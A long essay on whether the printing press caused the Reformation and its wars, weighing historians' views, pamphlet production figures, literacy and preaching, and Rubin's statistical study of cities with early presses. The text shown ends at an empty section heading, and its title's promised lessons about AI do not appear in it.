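# Printing, Propaganda and Religious War: What Historians Conclude, and What It Tells Us About AI

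## The claim that printing caused the Reformation and its wars

The Protestant Reformation was the sixteenth-century religious movement that split the western Church into the Catholic Church and several Protestant churches. It began in the German lands, about seventy years after the printing press was invented there. Its first leader, the friar and professor Martin Luther (1483–1546), published more than any other pamphleteer of his time. Wars between Catholics and Protestants broke out at intervals for more than a century afterwards. Many writers have concluded from these facts that the press caused the Reformation, which in turn caused the wars.

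The claim is nearly as old as the Reformation. Luther described printing as God's "latest and greatest gift". In 1542 Johann Sleidan, one of the first historians of the movement, wrote that God had given printing to the Germans so that they could bring the gospel to the rest of the world. Both remarks appear in David Bagchi's *Printing, Propaganda, and Public Opinion* (2016), a survey of research on the subject. Modern popular versions make the same claim without the role for God. World History Encyclopedia's *The Printing Press & the Protestant Reformation*, for instance, credits the establishment of the Protestant vision of Christianity "largely" to the power of the press.

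### Dates and actors

Johann Gutenberg, a goldsmith in Mainz, developed printing with movable metal type around 1450. By 1500 more than two hundred European towns had presses, according to Edwards's *Printing, Propaganda, and Martin Luther* (1994). In 1517 Luther, who taught theology at Wittenberg in Saxony, issued ninety-five theses against indulgences, the Church's grants of relief from the punishment due for sins. He wrote the theses in Latin, for other scholars. Edwards points out that the wider German public first encountered him through a short German tract, the *Sermon on Indulgences and Grace* of 1518.

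Luther lived in the Holy Roman Empire, a union of German and neighbouring territories under an elected emperor, in which princes and cities largely governed themselves. In 1521 the emperor, Charles V, had him appear before the Diet, the Empire's assembly, at Worms. The officials there demanded that he retract his books. He refused, and the Edict of Worms made him an outlaw and banned his writings, with special mention of unauthorised printing. Whether the ban had any force depended on who governed a place. Luther's own prince, the elector of Saxony, hid him in a castle. Duke Georg, who ruled the other part of Saxony, forbade his printers to touch evangelical works. ("Evangelical" is the usual term for supporters of Luther's or a related reform in the 1520s, before "Protestant" became common.)

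Over the next three decades many princes and city councils took their territories out of the Catholic Church. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 accepted the result and let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his lands. It did not cover the Reformed, or Calvinist, churches, which were then growing in France, the Low Countries and parts of Germany. Those churches gained legal recognition in the Holy Roman Empire only in 1648, with the Peace of Westphalia, the treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War.

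| Conflict | Dates | Main parties |
|---|---|---|
| German Peasants' War | 1524–1525 | Peasants and some townspeople against lords and princes |
| Schmalkaldic War | 1546–1547 | Charles V against a league of Lutheran princes and cities |
| French Wars of Religion | 1562–1598 | Catholic and Reformed parties, with the crown between them or on the Catholic side |
| Dutch Revolt | 1568–1648 | Provinces of the Low Countries against the Spanish crown |
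| Thirty Years' War | 1618–1648 | The emperor and his allies against various German princes, and later Denmark, Sweden and France |
| British civil wars | 1639–1651 | The crown against opponents in Scotland, Ireland and England |

The Peasants' War was a revolt rather than a war between confessions, but it is relevant here because Catholic writers immediately blamed Luther's books for it. In the other conflicts, religion divided the parties, at least roughly, but historians disagree about whether it also caused the fighting.

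### The four links

The popular claim has four steps: presses produced pamphlets (short, cheap, unbound works written to influence the public), the pamphlets reached people, people and their rulers then changed religion, and the resulting division led to war. Each step needs its own evidence, and a historian can accept one and doubt another.

Nobody disputes that the presses produced pamphlets in great numbers. According to the figures Bagchi gives, the number of German-language editions quadrupled between 1518 and 1520 and almost doubled again by 1524. But the Reformation also affected printing. Pettegree argues in *Print and the Reformation* that it revolutionised the market for books. Printers were in business to make money, and religious controversy sold. The rise in printing after 1517 was therefore partly an effect of the Reformation, and cannot simply be used to measure how far printing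 caused it.

Perhaps one person in twenty in the German-speaking lands could read, which is a problem for the claim that pamphlets won over the population. A tract might persuade an individual, but a prince or a council decided what happened in the churches. *From the Social History of the Reformation (1960-1980) to the Reformation* (Gaganakis, 2013) reviews forty years of research on towns and quotes the historian Mack Holt's verdict that local society and politics mattered far more to the outcome in any one city than any universal explanation could. Under the Peace of Augsburg, the Empire went some sixty years without a general religious war, although its population was divided and its presses were busy throughout.

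### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

Much of the argument about printing depends on what people mean by "cause". A necessary cause is one without which the effect does not happen. Presses were necessary for the pamphlet campaign of the early 1520s. Edwards estimates that it produced more than six million copies in seven years, which no workforce of scribes could have matched. This does not show that presses were necessary for the Reformation, which might have spread more slowly, or less far, through preaching and handwritten copies.

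A sufficient cause can bring about its effect by itself. After 1555, a prince's decision was legally sufficient to change his territory's official religion between Catholic and Lutheran, whatever his subjects believed. The press was not sufficient to cause the Reformation. Europe had presses for two generations before Luther without any such upheaval, and Cologne, one of the largest printing centres in the Empire, stayed Catholic.

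A contributing cause makes an effect more likely, faster or larger, but the effect might have happened without it and would not have happened because of it alone. The Empire's political division contributed to the spread of evangelical print in this sense. When one ruler silenced a printer, competitors could keep printing under another ruler who tolerated or approved of their work. Some pamphlets would still have circulated under a stronger central government, but with more difficulty.

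These distinctions affect the whole argument from printing to war. If presses were necessary for the pamphlets, and pamphlets merely contributed to conversion, then presses merely contributed to conversion too. The Thirty Years' War also depended on dynastic quarrels, armies and foreign kings, all with causes of their own. Even where the press was necessary, that doesn't make it the main cause, since paper and Luther's education were also necessary for the pamphlets. It is more useful to ask how much the press contributed, which economists have tried to answer by comparing towns that had early presses with towns that did not.

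### What the historians hold

In a 1979 essay on towns and books, Bernd Moeller, a church historian at Göttingen, summed up the strong view that printing was necessary to the Reformation in the slogan "without printing, no Reformation". In the same year the American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein published *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change*, a two-volume study of the effects of printing on the Renaissance, the Reformation and modern science. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books remarked when it appeared that scholars had often mentioned the momentous consequences of printing but had usually avoided stating what they were. Eisenstein wrote that the Reformation was shaped from the outset, and "in large part ushered in", by the new powers of the press. In 1996 Bernd Hamm, another German church historian, called the Reformation a "media event". His phrase describes public communication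 as central to the Reformation, but it is a weaker claim than Moeller's about what would have happened without printing.

Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin had given printing a smaller role two decades before Moeller and Eisenstein wrote. Their *L'Apparition du livre* (1958), in English *The Coming of the Book*, is one of the founding works of book history, yet they called it ridiculous to treat the Reformation as the product of the press. They saw printing as one factor among several, and thought books did more to equip people who were already persuaded than to persuade them. Eisenstein (1980) thought this approach understated the importance of printing. She allowed that sceptics had good reason to fear exaggeration, but pointed out that the book was already at least a thousand years old by Gutenberg's time, and that the fifteenth century introduced a new process for duplicating books.

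Robert Scribner, a historian of popular culture in Reformation Germany, raised a different objection. Because most Germans could not read, he argued, they must have met the new faith through sermons, songs, tavern talk, images and ritual, and print was a secondary channel. Gaganakis reports a related criticism of Moeller, that his focus on pamphlets limited him to the educated elite.

The strength of this objection depends on where the preachers and talkers got their material. Edwards argues that the great majority of even the most engaged contemporaries never met Luther or heard him regularly, and that the sermons and conversations through which they learned of him went back, sometimes at several removes, to something printed. If he is right, much of the speech that Scribner had in mind passed on the influence of print. This pattern, in which a message goes first to literate and influential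 people and from them to everyone else, is called two-step communication. Edwards concludes that print was a major factor in spreading the message, but he dismisses Moeller's thesis, which he writes "lies in the realm of metaphysics", because there was a printing industry and there was a Reformation, and historians cannot rerun the events without one of them.

Both camps quote the English historian A. G. Dickens. *Western Christendom Disrupted* (2013), the Reformation chapter in Eisenstein's abridgement of her book, opens with a passage in which he calls Lutheranism "from the first the child of the printed book" and says that a revolution on this scale could scarcely have succeeded without the press. Sceptics prefer his joke about "Justification by Print Alone", from a 1974 book, which plays on Luther's central doctrine that God accepts sinners through faith alone, not good works. The two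 remarks are compatible, because Dickens thought the press close to necessary for a Reformation of that size but mocked anyone who thought it sufficient.

### Did print make texts trustworthy?

Eisenstein's larger theory rests on what she called typographical fixity. A scribe introduces new errors with every copy, but a press produces hundreds of substantially identical copies. Readers in distant places can therefore discuss the same page, report its mistakes and have the next edition corrected, which lets knowledge accumulate instead of decaying. She calls such fixity "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning" in a passage reproduced on the website A Working Library.

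Adrian Johns, a historian of science, attacked this premise in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), arguing that early printed books were no more fixed or reliable than manuscripts. Readers came to trust them only after printers, booksellers and scholars had worked out ways of vouching for them. Johns (2006) restated the point in a review of a book by the bibliographer David McKitterick, who had documented how much variation early presses introduced. In his account, communities make texts uniform, and the press is one of the means they use. Johns and Elizabeth Eisenstein debated the question in the *American Historical Review* in 2002, and neither conceded.

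Luther's experience fits Johns's argument rather well, because printing alone did not make his texts trustworthy. In 1525 he complained that rival printers pirated his work so hastily that he no longer recognised it, with passages missing, moved or uncorrected. He had begun in 1524 to put elaborate woodcut marks on his authorised editions so that buyers could tell them from the rest.

This dispute matters less for the Reformation than for the history of science. A pamphlet campaign needs speed, quantity and low cost, and a careless reprint still carried Luther's name and most of his argument into a new town. The dispute does weaken the idea that print delivered one uniform message, and readers could interpret even an accurate text in different ways. Dickens wrote that Luther could make "exact, standardized and ineradicable impressions" on European minds, but Edwards found much less uniformity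 in works printed in Strasbourg. Luther's early defenders there agreed on the authority of Scripture, but a number of them passed over his teaching on faith and presented the Bible as a divine law to obey, which was not what he meant.

Specialists still disagree about the wider theory. Stallybrass reports that most scholars in the field think Johns discredited Eisenstein, but argues that her main claim, that printing had a revolutionary effect, is even stronger than she proposed. Eisenstein answered her critics in a later edition and reaffirmed this claim. Johns admitted in 2006 that the revisionists had yet to write a synthesis to rival hers.

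### How opinion swung

Bagchi thinks the study of Reformation printing is unusually subject to scholarly fashion, and its history supports this. In 1930 Gottfried Blochwitz was the first to argue seriously that pamphlets deserved research, and he took them as proof that Luther's message had reached every level of society. Under the Nazis, some German scholars presented Luther's use of print as a forerunner of Hitler's use of radio and newsreels. Interest declined after the war, perhaps for that reason. It recovered in the mid-1970s, when historians could analyse library catalogues by computer, follow the model of French book history, and draw new questions from theories of mass communication.

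Three editions of a standard handbook, *Reformation Europe: A Guide to Research* and its successors, give a rough indication of how historians' interest in printing later changed. The 1982 volume had a chapter on pamphlet literature, but the 1992 volume had nothing specifically on pamphlets or on printing in general. By the third edition, in 2008, book history was flourishing again.

There were good reasons for the doubts of the years around 1990. Literacy was low. Estimates of what printers produced were subject to survival bias, because they rest on the copies now in libraries, and collectors had favoured famous names, Luther's above all. Historians had also come to suspect that educated reformers wrote many of the pamphlets in the voice of simple peasants, to suggest a groundswell of support. Scholars looking for popular opinion turned to court and church archives instead.

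Bagchi accepts much of this but concludes that the sceptics went too far. Catholic authorities clearly feared the press, and many cities issued and strictly enforced local ordinances in support of the Edict of Worms. They also banned unauthorised preaching, but the Catholic controversialist Johann Cochlaeus thought print posed a particular danger because an unwary reader might pick up a heretical book fifty years later and start the trouble again. This is good evidence that opponents feared print but weaker evidence that they were right to, and Bagchi concedes that nobody knows how effectively the pamphlets changed minds.

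The revived book history also makes more modest claims than the work of the 1970s. Its practitioners treat print, speech, song and image as parts of one process of communication, and Gaganakis stresses how far printed propaganda was adapted to the habits of an oral culture. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, accept that the printed book played a crucial part in Germany in Luther's first years as a public figure, but question whether the German pattern holds for the rest of Europe, where most of the later religious wars took place.

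## How pamphlets were made, counted and heard

Most historians use the definition of a Reformation pamphlet given by Hans-Joachim Köhler, who directed a project at Tübingen to collect and analyse the pamphlets of 1500 to 1530. As Bagchi reports it, a pamphlet was a self-contained, unbound work of more than one page. Its author wrote it for a particular occasion and addressed the general public, hoping to influence events (Köhler called this agitation), beliefs (propaganda) or both. The definition excludes the broadsheet, a single sheet printed on one side, usually with a woodcut above some text. People in the 1520s called a pamphlet a *Büchlein*, or little book. The modern German term, *Flugschrift* ("flying writing"), dates from the 1780s.

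### From type to pamphlet

A printing shop first needed type. A craftsman engraved each letter on a steel punch, struck the punch into softer metal to form a mould, and cast as many copies of the letter as the shop required. A compositor picked out the letters one at a time and assembled them, in mirror image, into lines and pages. He locked the pages into a frame called a forme. Another worker inked the forme and used the press to push a sheet of paper against it. The shop printed the back of the sheet from a second forme. Once the shop had printed enough sheets, the compositor took the pages apart and put the letters back for the next job.

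Most pamphlets were quartos, made by folding each printed sheet twice to give four leaves, or eight pages. The compositor had to arrange four pages on each side of the flat sheet so that they would be in order after folding. Two sheets made a pamphlet of sixteen pages, each roughly eight inches by six. According to Edwards, more than half of the pamphlets that Köhler's team identified had sixteen pages or fewer, although longer ones raised the average to about thirty-two. The shop might stitch the sheets together but gave them no cover, so the title page had to attract the buyer, often with a woodcut or a decorative border.

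Köhler estimated the price at one or two pennies a sheet. At two pennies a sheet, an average pamphlet of four sheets would have cost eight pennies, which was about a third of a journeyman's daily wage, or the price of a hen. A sixteen-page pamphlet would have cost half as much. Edwards calls the evidence for these prices sketchy. If they are roughly right, a craftsman could have bought a pamphlet now and then, but he would have noticed the expense.

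Small jobs also suited the printers. A pamphlet needed much less paper and type than an ordinary book, and a shop could fit one in between larger jobs when something happened that people wanted to read about. Few printers thought such cheap work was worth proofreading. Pedlars carried the copies from town to town, advertised them with jingles, and could hide them in a pack or under their clothes if an official appeared.

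### Why printers favoured Luther

A pamphlet usually reached a distant town because a printer there made his own edition of it. Carrying paper overland was expensive, printing was fairly cheap, and there was no copyright. A Strasbourg printer who saw demand for a Wittenberg pamphlet therefore set it in type again, without asking the author or the first printer. Much of Luther's circulation came from such local editions. By Edwards's count, presses in the German-speaking lands had issued 1,820 printings of his works by the end of 1525, excluding Bibles. Wittenberg, where he lived, produced 413 of them, and Augsburg, some 400 kilometres to the south, produced 397.

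The number of printings per year rose from 87 in 1518 to 275 in 1520 and peaked at 390 in 1523. Only 27 of the 275 in 1520 were first editions; the rest were reprints. A printer took less risk reissuing a text that others had already sold than trying something new, and Luther was the safest author to print. His German works went through 1,465 printings between 1518 and 1525, compared with 125 for Andreas Karlstadt, his colleague at Wittenberg and the next most popular evangelical author.

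Leipzig shows how much this trade was worth. Up to 1520 the city printed more of Luther than any other, with 156 printings to Wittenberg's 113. After Duke George banned evangelical works, the number fell to 15 over the next five years. In 1524 the city council petitioned the duke on behalf of the printers, who said they were in danger of losing their homes and livelihoods. They said they could not sell what people wanted, while their plentiful Catholic works were "desired by no one and cannot even be given away". The printers had reason to exaggerate, but figures for other towns support them and suggest that the ban had moved the business elsewhere. In Erfurt, which lay outside the duke's control, printings of Luther rose from 4 to 161 over the same two periods.

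Not all printers followed the market. Bagchi names several who worked only for the Catholic side, apparently from conviction, and a few who printed for both. Some ran serious risks. Luther prosecuted Hans Hergot of Nuremberg for publishing falsified copies of his New Testament, and in 1527 Hergot was executed, at Duke Georg's instigation, for printing a pamphlet that described a society that held property in common.

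Total pamphlet production rose more than fortyfold between 1517 and 1524, and the main language changed from Latin to German. In 1519 the presses produced about three Latin pamphlets for every German one. By 1521 the ratio had reversed, and in 1522 it was nine German to one Latin. Catholic controversialists were slower to switch, and about three in five of their works between 1518 and 1555 were in Latin, which only clergy and other educated people could read.

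Edwards treats reprints as an indirect measure of public interest, because printers lost money when they misjudged demand. This seems reasonable, as long as interest is not mistaken for agreement. Hieronymus Emser, Duke Georg's chaplain, for example, read Luther's pamphlets closely enough to fill a book with incriminating extracts. Buyers also wanted more than polemic, since about two in five printings of Luther's works up to 1525 were sermons.

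### How fast the theses spread

Stories about the speed of print often start with the ninety-five theses. In *We are an information revolution species*, an essay on AI, the University of Chicago historian Palmer (2023) writes that the theses were in print in London seventeen days after Luther released them in Wittenberg. That would be 17 November 1517, counting from the usual date of 31 October. Bibliographers have identified no early printing from London.

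*Sources for and against the Posting of the Ninety-Five Theses* (Leppin and Wengert, 2015) collects documents that point to a slower start. On 31 October Luther sent the theses to Albrecht, the archbishop of Mainz. Whether he also posted them on a church door in Wittenberg is an open question, and Leppin and Wengert disagree about it. On 11 November he sent them to Johannes Lang, a fellow friar in Erfurt. Christoph Scheurl, a lawyer in Nuremberg with many scholarly friends, mentioned in a letter of 5 January 1518 that he had received them. He later complained that Luther had not sent them to him at once.

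Three printings of the *Ninety-Five Theses* probably date from the last weeks of 1517, one each from Leipzig, Nuremberg and Basel. The Library of Congress, in its entry for the work, estimates that about 300 copies of each were printed. None of the three has an imprint, according to *The first editions of Luther 95 theses (1517-1518)*, so even the dates and places are inferred. There may have been an earlier Wittenberg printing, but no copy survives.

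A better-known claim, that the theses crossed Germany in a fortnight, comes from a polemic Luther wrote against Duke Heinrich of Braunschweig in 1541. Cambridge University Library repeats it only as something known "by repute". Luther's letters from the time are better evidence. In March 1518 he told Scheurl that people had printed and copied the theses far more often than he had expected. He regretted this, because he thought theses were the wrong form for teaching the public. They had certainly spread quickly for Latin propositions, but over weeks and months. Scheurl recalled ten years later that people had often copied them out by hand and sent them around Germany as news.

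Luther responded to the problem by writing the *Sermon on Indulgences and Grace* in plain German. Printers across the Empire reissued it more than twenty times. Historians usually assume a thousand copies per printing, which gives a total of more than 20,000. The three Latin printings of the theses came to about 900 copies.

### From editions to copies

Most of the large totals in the literature depend on the assumption that printers made a thousand copies of each edition. An edition is one setting of a text in type, and the print run is the number of copies printed from it. Historians can count the editions that survive in libraries, but they usually have to guess the print run. For 1524, the peak year, a common estimate is 2,400 pamphlets and 2.4 million copies, which implies 1,000 copies of each. Actual runs varied widely. The first Wittenberg edition of Luther's *To the Christian Nobility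 of the German Nation* (1520) had a run of 4,000 copies, which sold out within two weeks.

The number of editions is also uncertain. Edwards, using Köhler's figures, gives about 10,000 from 1500 to 1530, with a little over 16% of them in 1524. That is roughly 1,600 for that year, a third fewer than the common estimate.

Edwards's most quoted figure is six million copies between 1516 and 1546 for a population of twelve million, or one copy for every two people. He began with his own count of Luther's works, about 3,100 printings, or 3.1 million copies. In Strasbourg, other evangelicals published about four treatises for every five by Luther, and he applied this ratio to the whole Empire to get another 2.5 million. He then added 600,000 copies for Catholic authors, which brought the total to a little over six million.

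Edwards then reckoned that six million copies made twenty for each person who could read. His own literacy figure of 5% gives ten, since 5% of twelve million people is 600,000 readers. If 10% could read, the upper end of the usual range, there were five copies each. Literacy would have to be 2.5% to reach twenty. Bagchi repeats the figure of twenty and also places all six million copies in the early 1520s, which makes the output look much more concentrated than it was in Edwards's calculation.

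The assumed print run matters just as much. The table shows copies per reader over the thirty years, for 6,200 editions and twelve million people.

| Copies per edition | Total copies | Per reader at 5% literacy | Per reader at 10% literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.1 million | 5 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6.2 million | 10 | 5 |
| 1,500 | 9.3 million | 16 | 8 |

The error matters because Edwards used the figure to argue that historians had underestimated literacy. Ten copies per reader in thirty years is one every three years, which a small reading public could easily have bought. He has a stronger case for the busiest years. In a separate estimate, he puts the output of 1520 to 1526 at 6.6 million copies, or eleven per reader in seven years. But even in 1524, on the higher estimate, the average was only four pamphlets per reader, which cost a journeyman less than a day and a half's wages. Preachers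 and scholars presumably bought many more.

There may still have been more readers than the usual estimates suggest. Bagchi mentions mid-century miners in the Austrian Tyrol who owned theological books in German and Latin, including works by Luther and his Catholic opponent Johann Eck. This is better evidence of wider literacy than the number of copies per person.

Edwards's two totals are also hard to reconcile, because his total for seven years is larger than his total for thirty. The seven-year total comes from Köhler's count of all pamphlets, on any subject. The thirty-year total depends on the Strasbourg ratio, which implies that Luther wrote half of everything printed in the controversy. But Köhler put Luther's share of all pamphlets up to 1530 at only 20%, and Edwards himself suspected that the other evangelicals' publications together outnumbered Luther's in the early years. The thirty-year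 total is therefore probably too low.

Survival bias affects all these figures, and not always in the same direction. Pamphlets circulated unbound and fell apart, and in later centuries people traded them as scrap paper. Some editions must have disappeared completely, which makes the counts too low. But the collectors' preference for Luther exaggerates his share. Germany had no register of new publications like the one England's Stationers' Company kept, so historians can't check library holdings against one. Bagchi reports that 47% of the pamphlets in Köhler's project are undated, so any count by year relies on scholars' judgements about typefaces, decoration and contents.

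Between 1518 and 1544, printers issued about five printings of Luther in German for every one by any Catholic controversialist. Selective collecting may have widened this gap but probably did not create it, because the Leipzig printers were complaining about the same imbalance in 1524. Finer comparisons, such as the ranking of minor authors or the exact size of the peak, are much less reliable.

Boettcher, a historian who reviewed Edwards's book, raised the more basic objection that counting pamphlets does not show how people understood or used them. A future historian, she wrote, could count the computers per head in the twentieth century and still not know how people understood them or what they used them for.

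### Reaching people who could not read

About 10% of the Empire's population lived in towns, where perhaps 30% of men could read. History Today's *Popular Propaganda for the German Reformation* suggests that many of those who could read only stumbled through a few lines. People who could not read relied on others reading aloud to them, or on sermons, songs and pictures.

Pamphleteers certainly expected people to read their work aloud. In *Karsthans*, a dialogue from early in the controversy, the peasant hero has his son read books to him, and the characters of Luther and the Catholic satirist Thomas Murner each urge him to add their own books. The scene shows what its author found plausible, but not how often it happened. Outside fiction, people in Basel seem to have given impromptu sermons from books in taverns, and evangelicals boasted that the preaching in the taverns was better than in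 church. Pettegree doubts that the practice was widespread, because literate and illiterate people kept a strict social distance.

He also warns against assuming that everyone who owned a book could read it. His example is Lieven de Zomere, a baker in Ghent who said he had many works by Luther but asked a local cleric to read one of them, *The Babylonian Captivity of the Church*, aloud to him. Pettegree thinks such buyers wanted to share in the excitement of forbidden ideas. Bagchi offers a simpler explanation, that the baker could read Dutch and Low German but not Latin.

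Songs depended even less on reading, since most people could learn them by ear. Luther wrote two dozen German hymns between the middle of 1523 and the middle of 1524, and four evangelical hymnbooks came out in 1524. In Magdeburg and Göttingen, crowds sang protest hymns as they moved through the streets.

Pictures are more complicated. The most famous example is the *Passional of Christ and Antichrist* (1521), in which woodcuts by the painter Lucas Cranach contrast Christ with the pope. In one pair, Christ carries his cross, while the pope travels in a litter on other men's shoulders. Anybody could grasp the insult, but the captions, written partly by Luther's colleague Philipp Melanchthon, drew out the religious argument.

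Many woodcuts were harder to follow. *The Poor Common Ass* (1525) shows an ass, representing the common people, with Tyranny, Usury and Hypocrisy on its back and an angel with a sword blocking its way. It makes most sense to viewers who remember the biblical story of Balaam, whose ass saw an angel that he could not. Scribner, the leading modern authority on these images, missed the allusion and took the picture to be fatalistic. An illiterate farmhand could therefore have misread it too, although Bagchi thinks viewers would have understood the basic message anyway.

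Scribner also argued that pictures attacking the pope worked much better than pictures that tried to explain the new faith. The attacks may have been more effective, but they were not the most common kind of illustration. Köhler examined 519 illustrated title pages from 1501 to 1530 and classed 213 as explaining the contents and only 82 as polemical. His sample left out broadsheets, which often circulated in public places among people who could not read, according to German History in Documents and Images (2025). Pictures were mainly a Lutheran method, and sixteenth-century Calvinist publishers largely avoided them.

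Most people probably heard the evangelical message from a preacher, in the second stage of two-step communication. According to Edwards, Luther's *On the Freedom of a Christian* went through about a dozen reprints in a year or two, or some 13,000 copies. He also cites the Strasbourg preacher Mattheus Zell, who wrote in 1523 that more than three thousand people had already heard him teach what he was now publishing. A few preachers with audiences that size could reach more people than all the copies of a very successful pamphlet.

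Scribner collected biographical data on 176 of these preachers, who were active in Germany up to about 1550. Three-quarters had been to university, and half had begun or completed a higher degree. About a third came from religious orders, 42% were other clergy, and 20% were laymen, mostly teachers. More than two-thirds of those whose ages are known were 40 or younger when they started. They were the sort of people who could afford pamphlets, read them in two languages and turn them into sermons, but nearly half came from the families of artisans or of the urban or rural poor.

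### Who spoke for the "common man"?

The preachers' origins matter to a dispute about what historians can learn from pamphlets. Many pamphlets were presented as speaking for the "common man", and about thirty were published under the names of people who called themselves peasants. They are rare evidence of what ordinary people thought if peasants wrote them, but evidence of a propaganda technique if educated reformers did.

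In her study of lay pamphleteers from 1519 to 1530, Miriam Chrisman assumed that educated clergy posing as laymen had written all thirty pamphlets. Edwards agrees that learned authors wrote most of the pamphlets supposedly by a "poor unlearned god-fearing layman". This is hard to prove for any single pamphlet, because around half of all Reformation pamphlets omit details such as the author, printer or date.

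Bagchi points out that ordinary people did sometimes publish under their own names. Chrisman identified 94 lay authors, of whom about 40% were artisans, middling townspeople or popular poets, and six were women. Many of the preachers in Scribner's data also wrote pamphlets, and Bagchi argues that if pamphleteers in general had similar backgrounds, nearly half of them had grown up among the people they claimed to represent. One preacher, Bartholomeus Rieseberg, worked as a farm labourer until he was 17, later enrolled at Wittenberg, and finally went back to his village as its pastor.

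Bagchi's argument is some evidence that the authors knew about ordinary life, but it does not show that their pamphlets recorded popular opinion. A preacher with a university degree had interests that his father, a weaver or a ploughman, did not share, and Bagchi concedes that education changed people's outlook. Counting authors is also misleading about what circulated. Among the eighteen leading evangelical writers in German up to 1525, the only craftsman was Hans Sachs, a Nuremberg shoemaker and poet, whose 51 printings were about 2% of the group's total.

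Edwards finds the pretence informative. For a few years, educated men thought sounding like peasants would help their cause, which they would hardly have thought if nobody cared about peasants' opinions. The pamphlets are good evidence of what reformers expected to persuade people, and the reprints show which versions sold. To learn the views of villagers who neither wrote nor bought pamphlets, historians need other sources, such as the demands rebels drew up in 1525.

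### Print and speech

Far more people heard the evangelical message than read it, so print was not the main way of reaching the audience directly. Print mattered mostly because it gave material to the people who spread the message by speaking. A sermon or a tavern argument reached only those present, yet in the early 1520s preachers in Strasbourg, Augsburg and Nuremberg who seldom or never met Luther took up his cause within a few years of one another. Cheap reprints are the best explanation of how so many of them could do so at once. Letters and handwritten copies could serve a circle of scholars, as they did with the theses, but not the whole clergy of the Empire and its literate townspeople.

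Sermons also became pamphlets. Zell preached his message before he published it, and many pamphlets were transcripts or summaries of sermons. Print then carried a successful sermon to other towns, where new preachers could use it. Since sermons and pamphlets drew on each other, it makes little sense to ask which came first, but only pamphlets could reach hundreds of places in the same year.

The weakest part of this account is the claim that pamphlets influenced preachers. Bagchi thinks readership is the aspect of the subject historians can be least certain about, and few preachers recorded which pamphlets they had read or what changed their minds. Some had a more direct source than pamphlets. Rieseberg, for example, enrolled at Wittenberg in 1518, when anyone could go and hear Luther lecture there.

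## What city data show about presses and conversion

Evidence about individual readers is scarce, but historians know which cities had presses and which became Protestant. Economists have tried to measure printing's influence by comparing these cities. If cities with presses converted more often than similar cities without them, printing probably contributed.

Similar cities with and without presses are hard to find. Printers settled where they could sell books, mostly in large, prosperous towns with many literate residents, and such towns might have welcomed reformers even without a press. Self-government may also have encouraged both printing and reform. Of the 65 imperial cities, which answered to the emperor and not to a local prince, 50 accepted the Reformation at least for a time, according to a count quoted in Jared Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2012). If printers also preferred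 these cities, a simple comparison would overstate the effect of the press. It could also understate the effect, because the Church was one of the printers' biggest early customers and drew them to cathedral cities, where a bishop could resist reform.

### Rubin's comparison

Rubin, an economist, set out to run the first statistical test of the connection. The 2012 version of his paper covers 756 cities in western and central Europe. He recorded whether each city had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. The Reformation cannot have caused any of these presses, because it began after 1500.

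The raw figures do not support the popular claim. By 1600, 30% of the 178 cities with presses were Protestant, compared with 35% of the 578 without. Among cities of at least 10,000 people, those with presses were more often Protestant (25% against 16%), but smaller cities with and without presses barely differed. All these gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

Rubin then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. He controlled for:

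- population and access to other markets
- location on a river, lake or coast
- status as an imperial city, or rule by a lay lord
- membership of the Hanseatic League, an association of northern trading towns
- a university by 1450 or a bishop by 1517
- distance from Wittenberg, and from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform movement.

He also compared cities only with others in the same country or, inside the Empire, in the same administrative region. This excludes countries and regions where every city had the same religion, such as Italy, which had many presses but no Protestant cities. It leaves 200 cities for 1530, 361 for 1560 and 316 for 1600.

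With all these controls, having a press made no difference to whether a city was Protestant in 1530. But cities with presses were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 11.0 points more likely in 1600. This sequence is odd because, if pamphlets converted cities, the effect should have been clearest in 1530, soon after the great pamphlet campaign.

Rubin had no figures for how literate each city was before printing, and he suspected that this omission distorted the result. Many literate people were clergy. A city with many educated clergy would have attracted printers but might also have resisted Luther. In that case the plain regression would understate the effect of the press.

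### Using distance from Mainz

Rubin got around this problem by using an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only by shifting the supposed cause. He chose distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had worked. The first printers were Gutenberg's assistants and business partners, and only a small group knew which alloys to use for casting type. Printing therefore spread outwards from Mainz, and nearby cities were more likely to get a press early. Rubin argues that this advantage had nothing to do with religion.

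An invented example shows how the method works. Suppose there are 200 towns, half of them near Mainz and half far away.

| Invented figures | Towns | With a press | Protestant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Mainz | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Far from Mainz | 100 | 20 | 38 |

Suppose also that 34 of the 80 towns with presses became Protestant (42.5%), as did 54 of the 120 towns without (45%). A direct comparison, which makes presses look useless, could be misleading because printers may have favoured cathedral towns, which were hard to convert.

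The instrumental method instead compares towns near Mainz with towns far away. The first stage estimates how much distance affects a town's chance of having a press. Here the chance is 60% near Mainz and 20% far away, a gap of 40 points. The second stage estimates how conversion changes with that predicted chance. Conversion is 50% near Mainz and 38% far away, a gap of 12 points. If the extra presses are the only reason for the extra conversions, 40 more presses per 100 towns produced 12 more Protestant towns. Having a press therefore raised a town's chance of converting by 12/40, or 30 points.

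Rubin uses the same logic but with exact distances, and he includes the controls in both stages. In his first stage, a city twice as far from Mainz as another was about 13 percentage points less likely to have a press. The table gives his final estimates, with 95% ranges calculated from his standard errors.

| Year | Plain regression | Using distance from Mainz | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1530 | 0.1 points | 52.1 points | 33 to 71 |
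| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points | 19 to 68 |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points | 1 to 56 |

Rubin concluded that early presses mattered most at the start of the Reformation and less later, when more cities had presses and politics and the Catholic recovery had become more important. According to the abstract of the published article, Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2014), an early press raised a city's chance of being Protestant in 1600 by "at minimum 29 percentage points". This matches the 28.7 in the 2012 version and is presumably the smallest of his main estimates. The range around the 2012 figure goes down almost to zero, so 29 is not a minimum in the statistical sense. Rubin's test for 1600 also found no clear sign of the hidden bias that the instrument is meant to remove, so the plain estimate of 11 points is as defensible for that year as 29.

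### How the estimate changed between drafts

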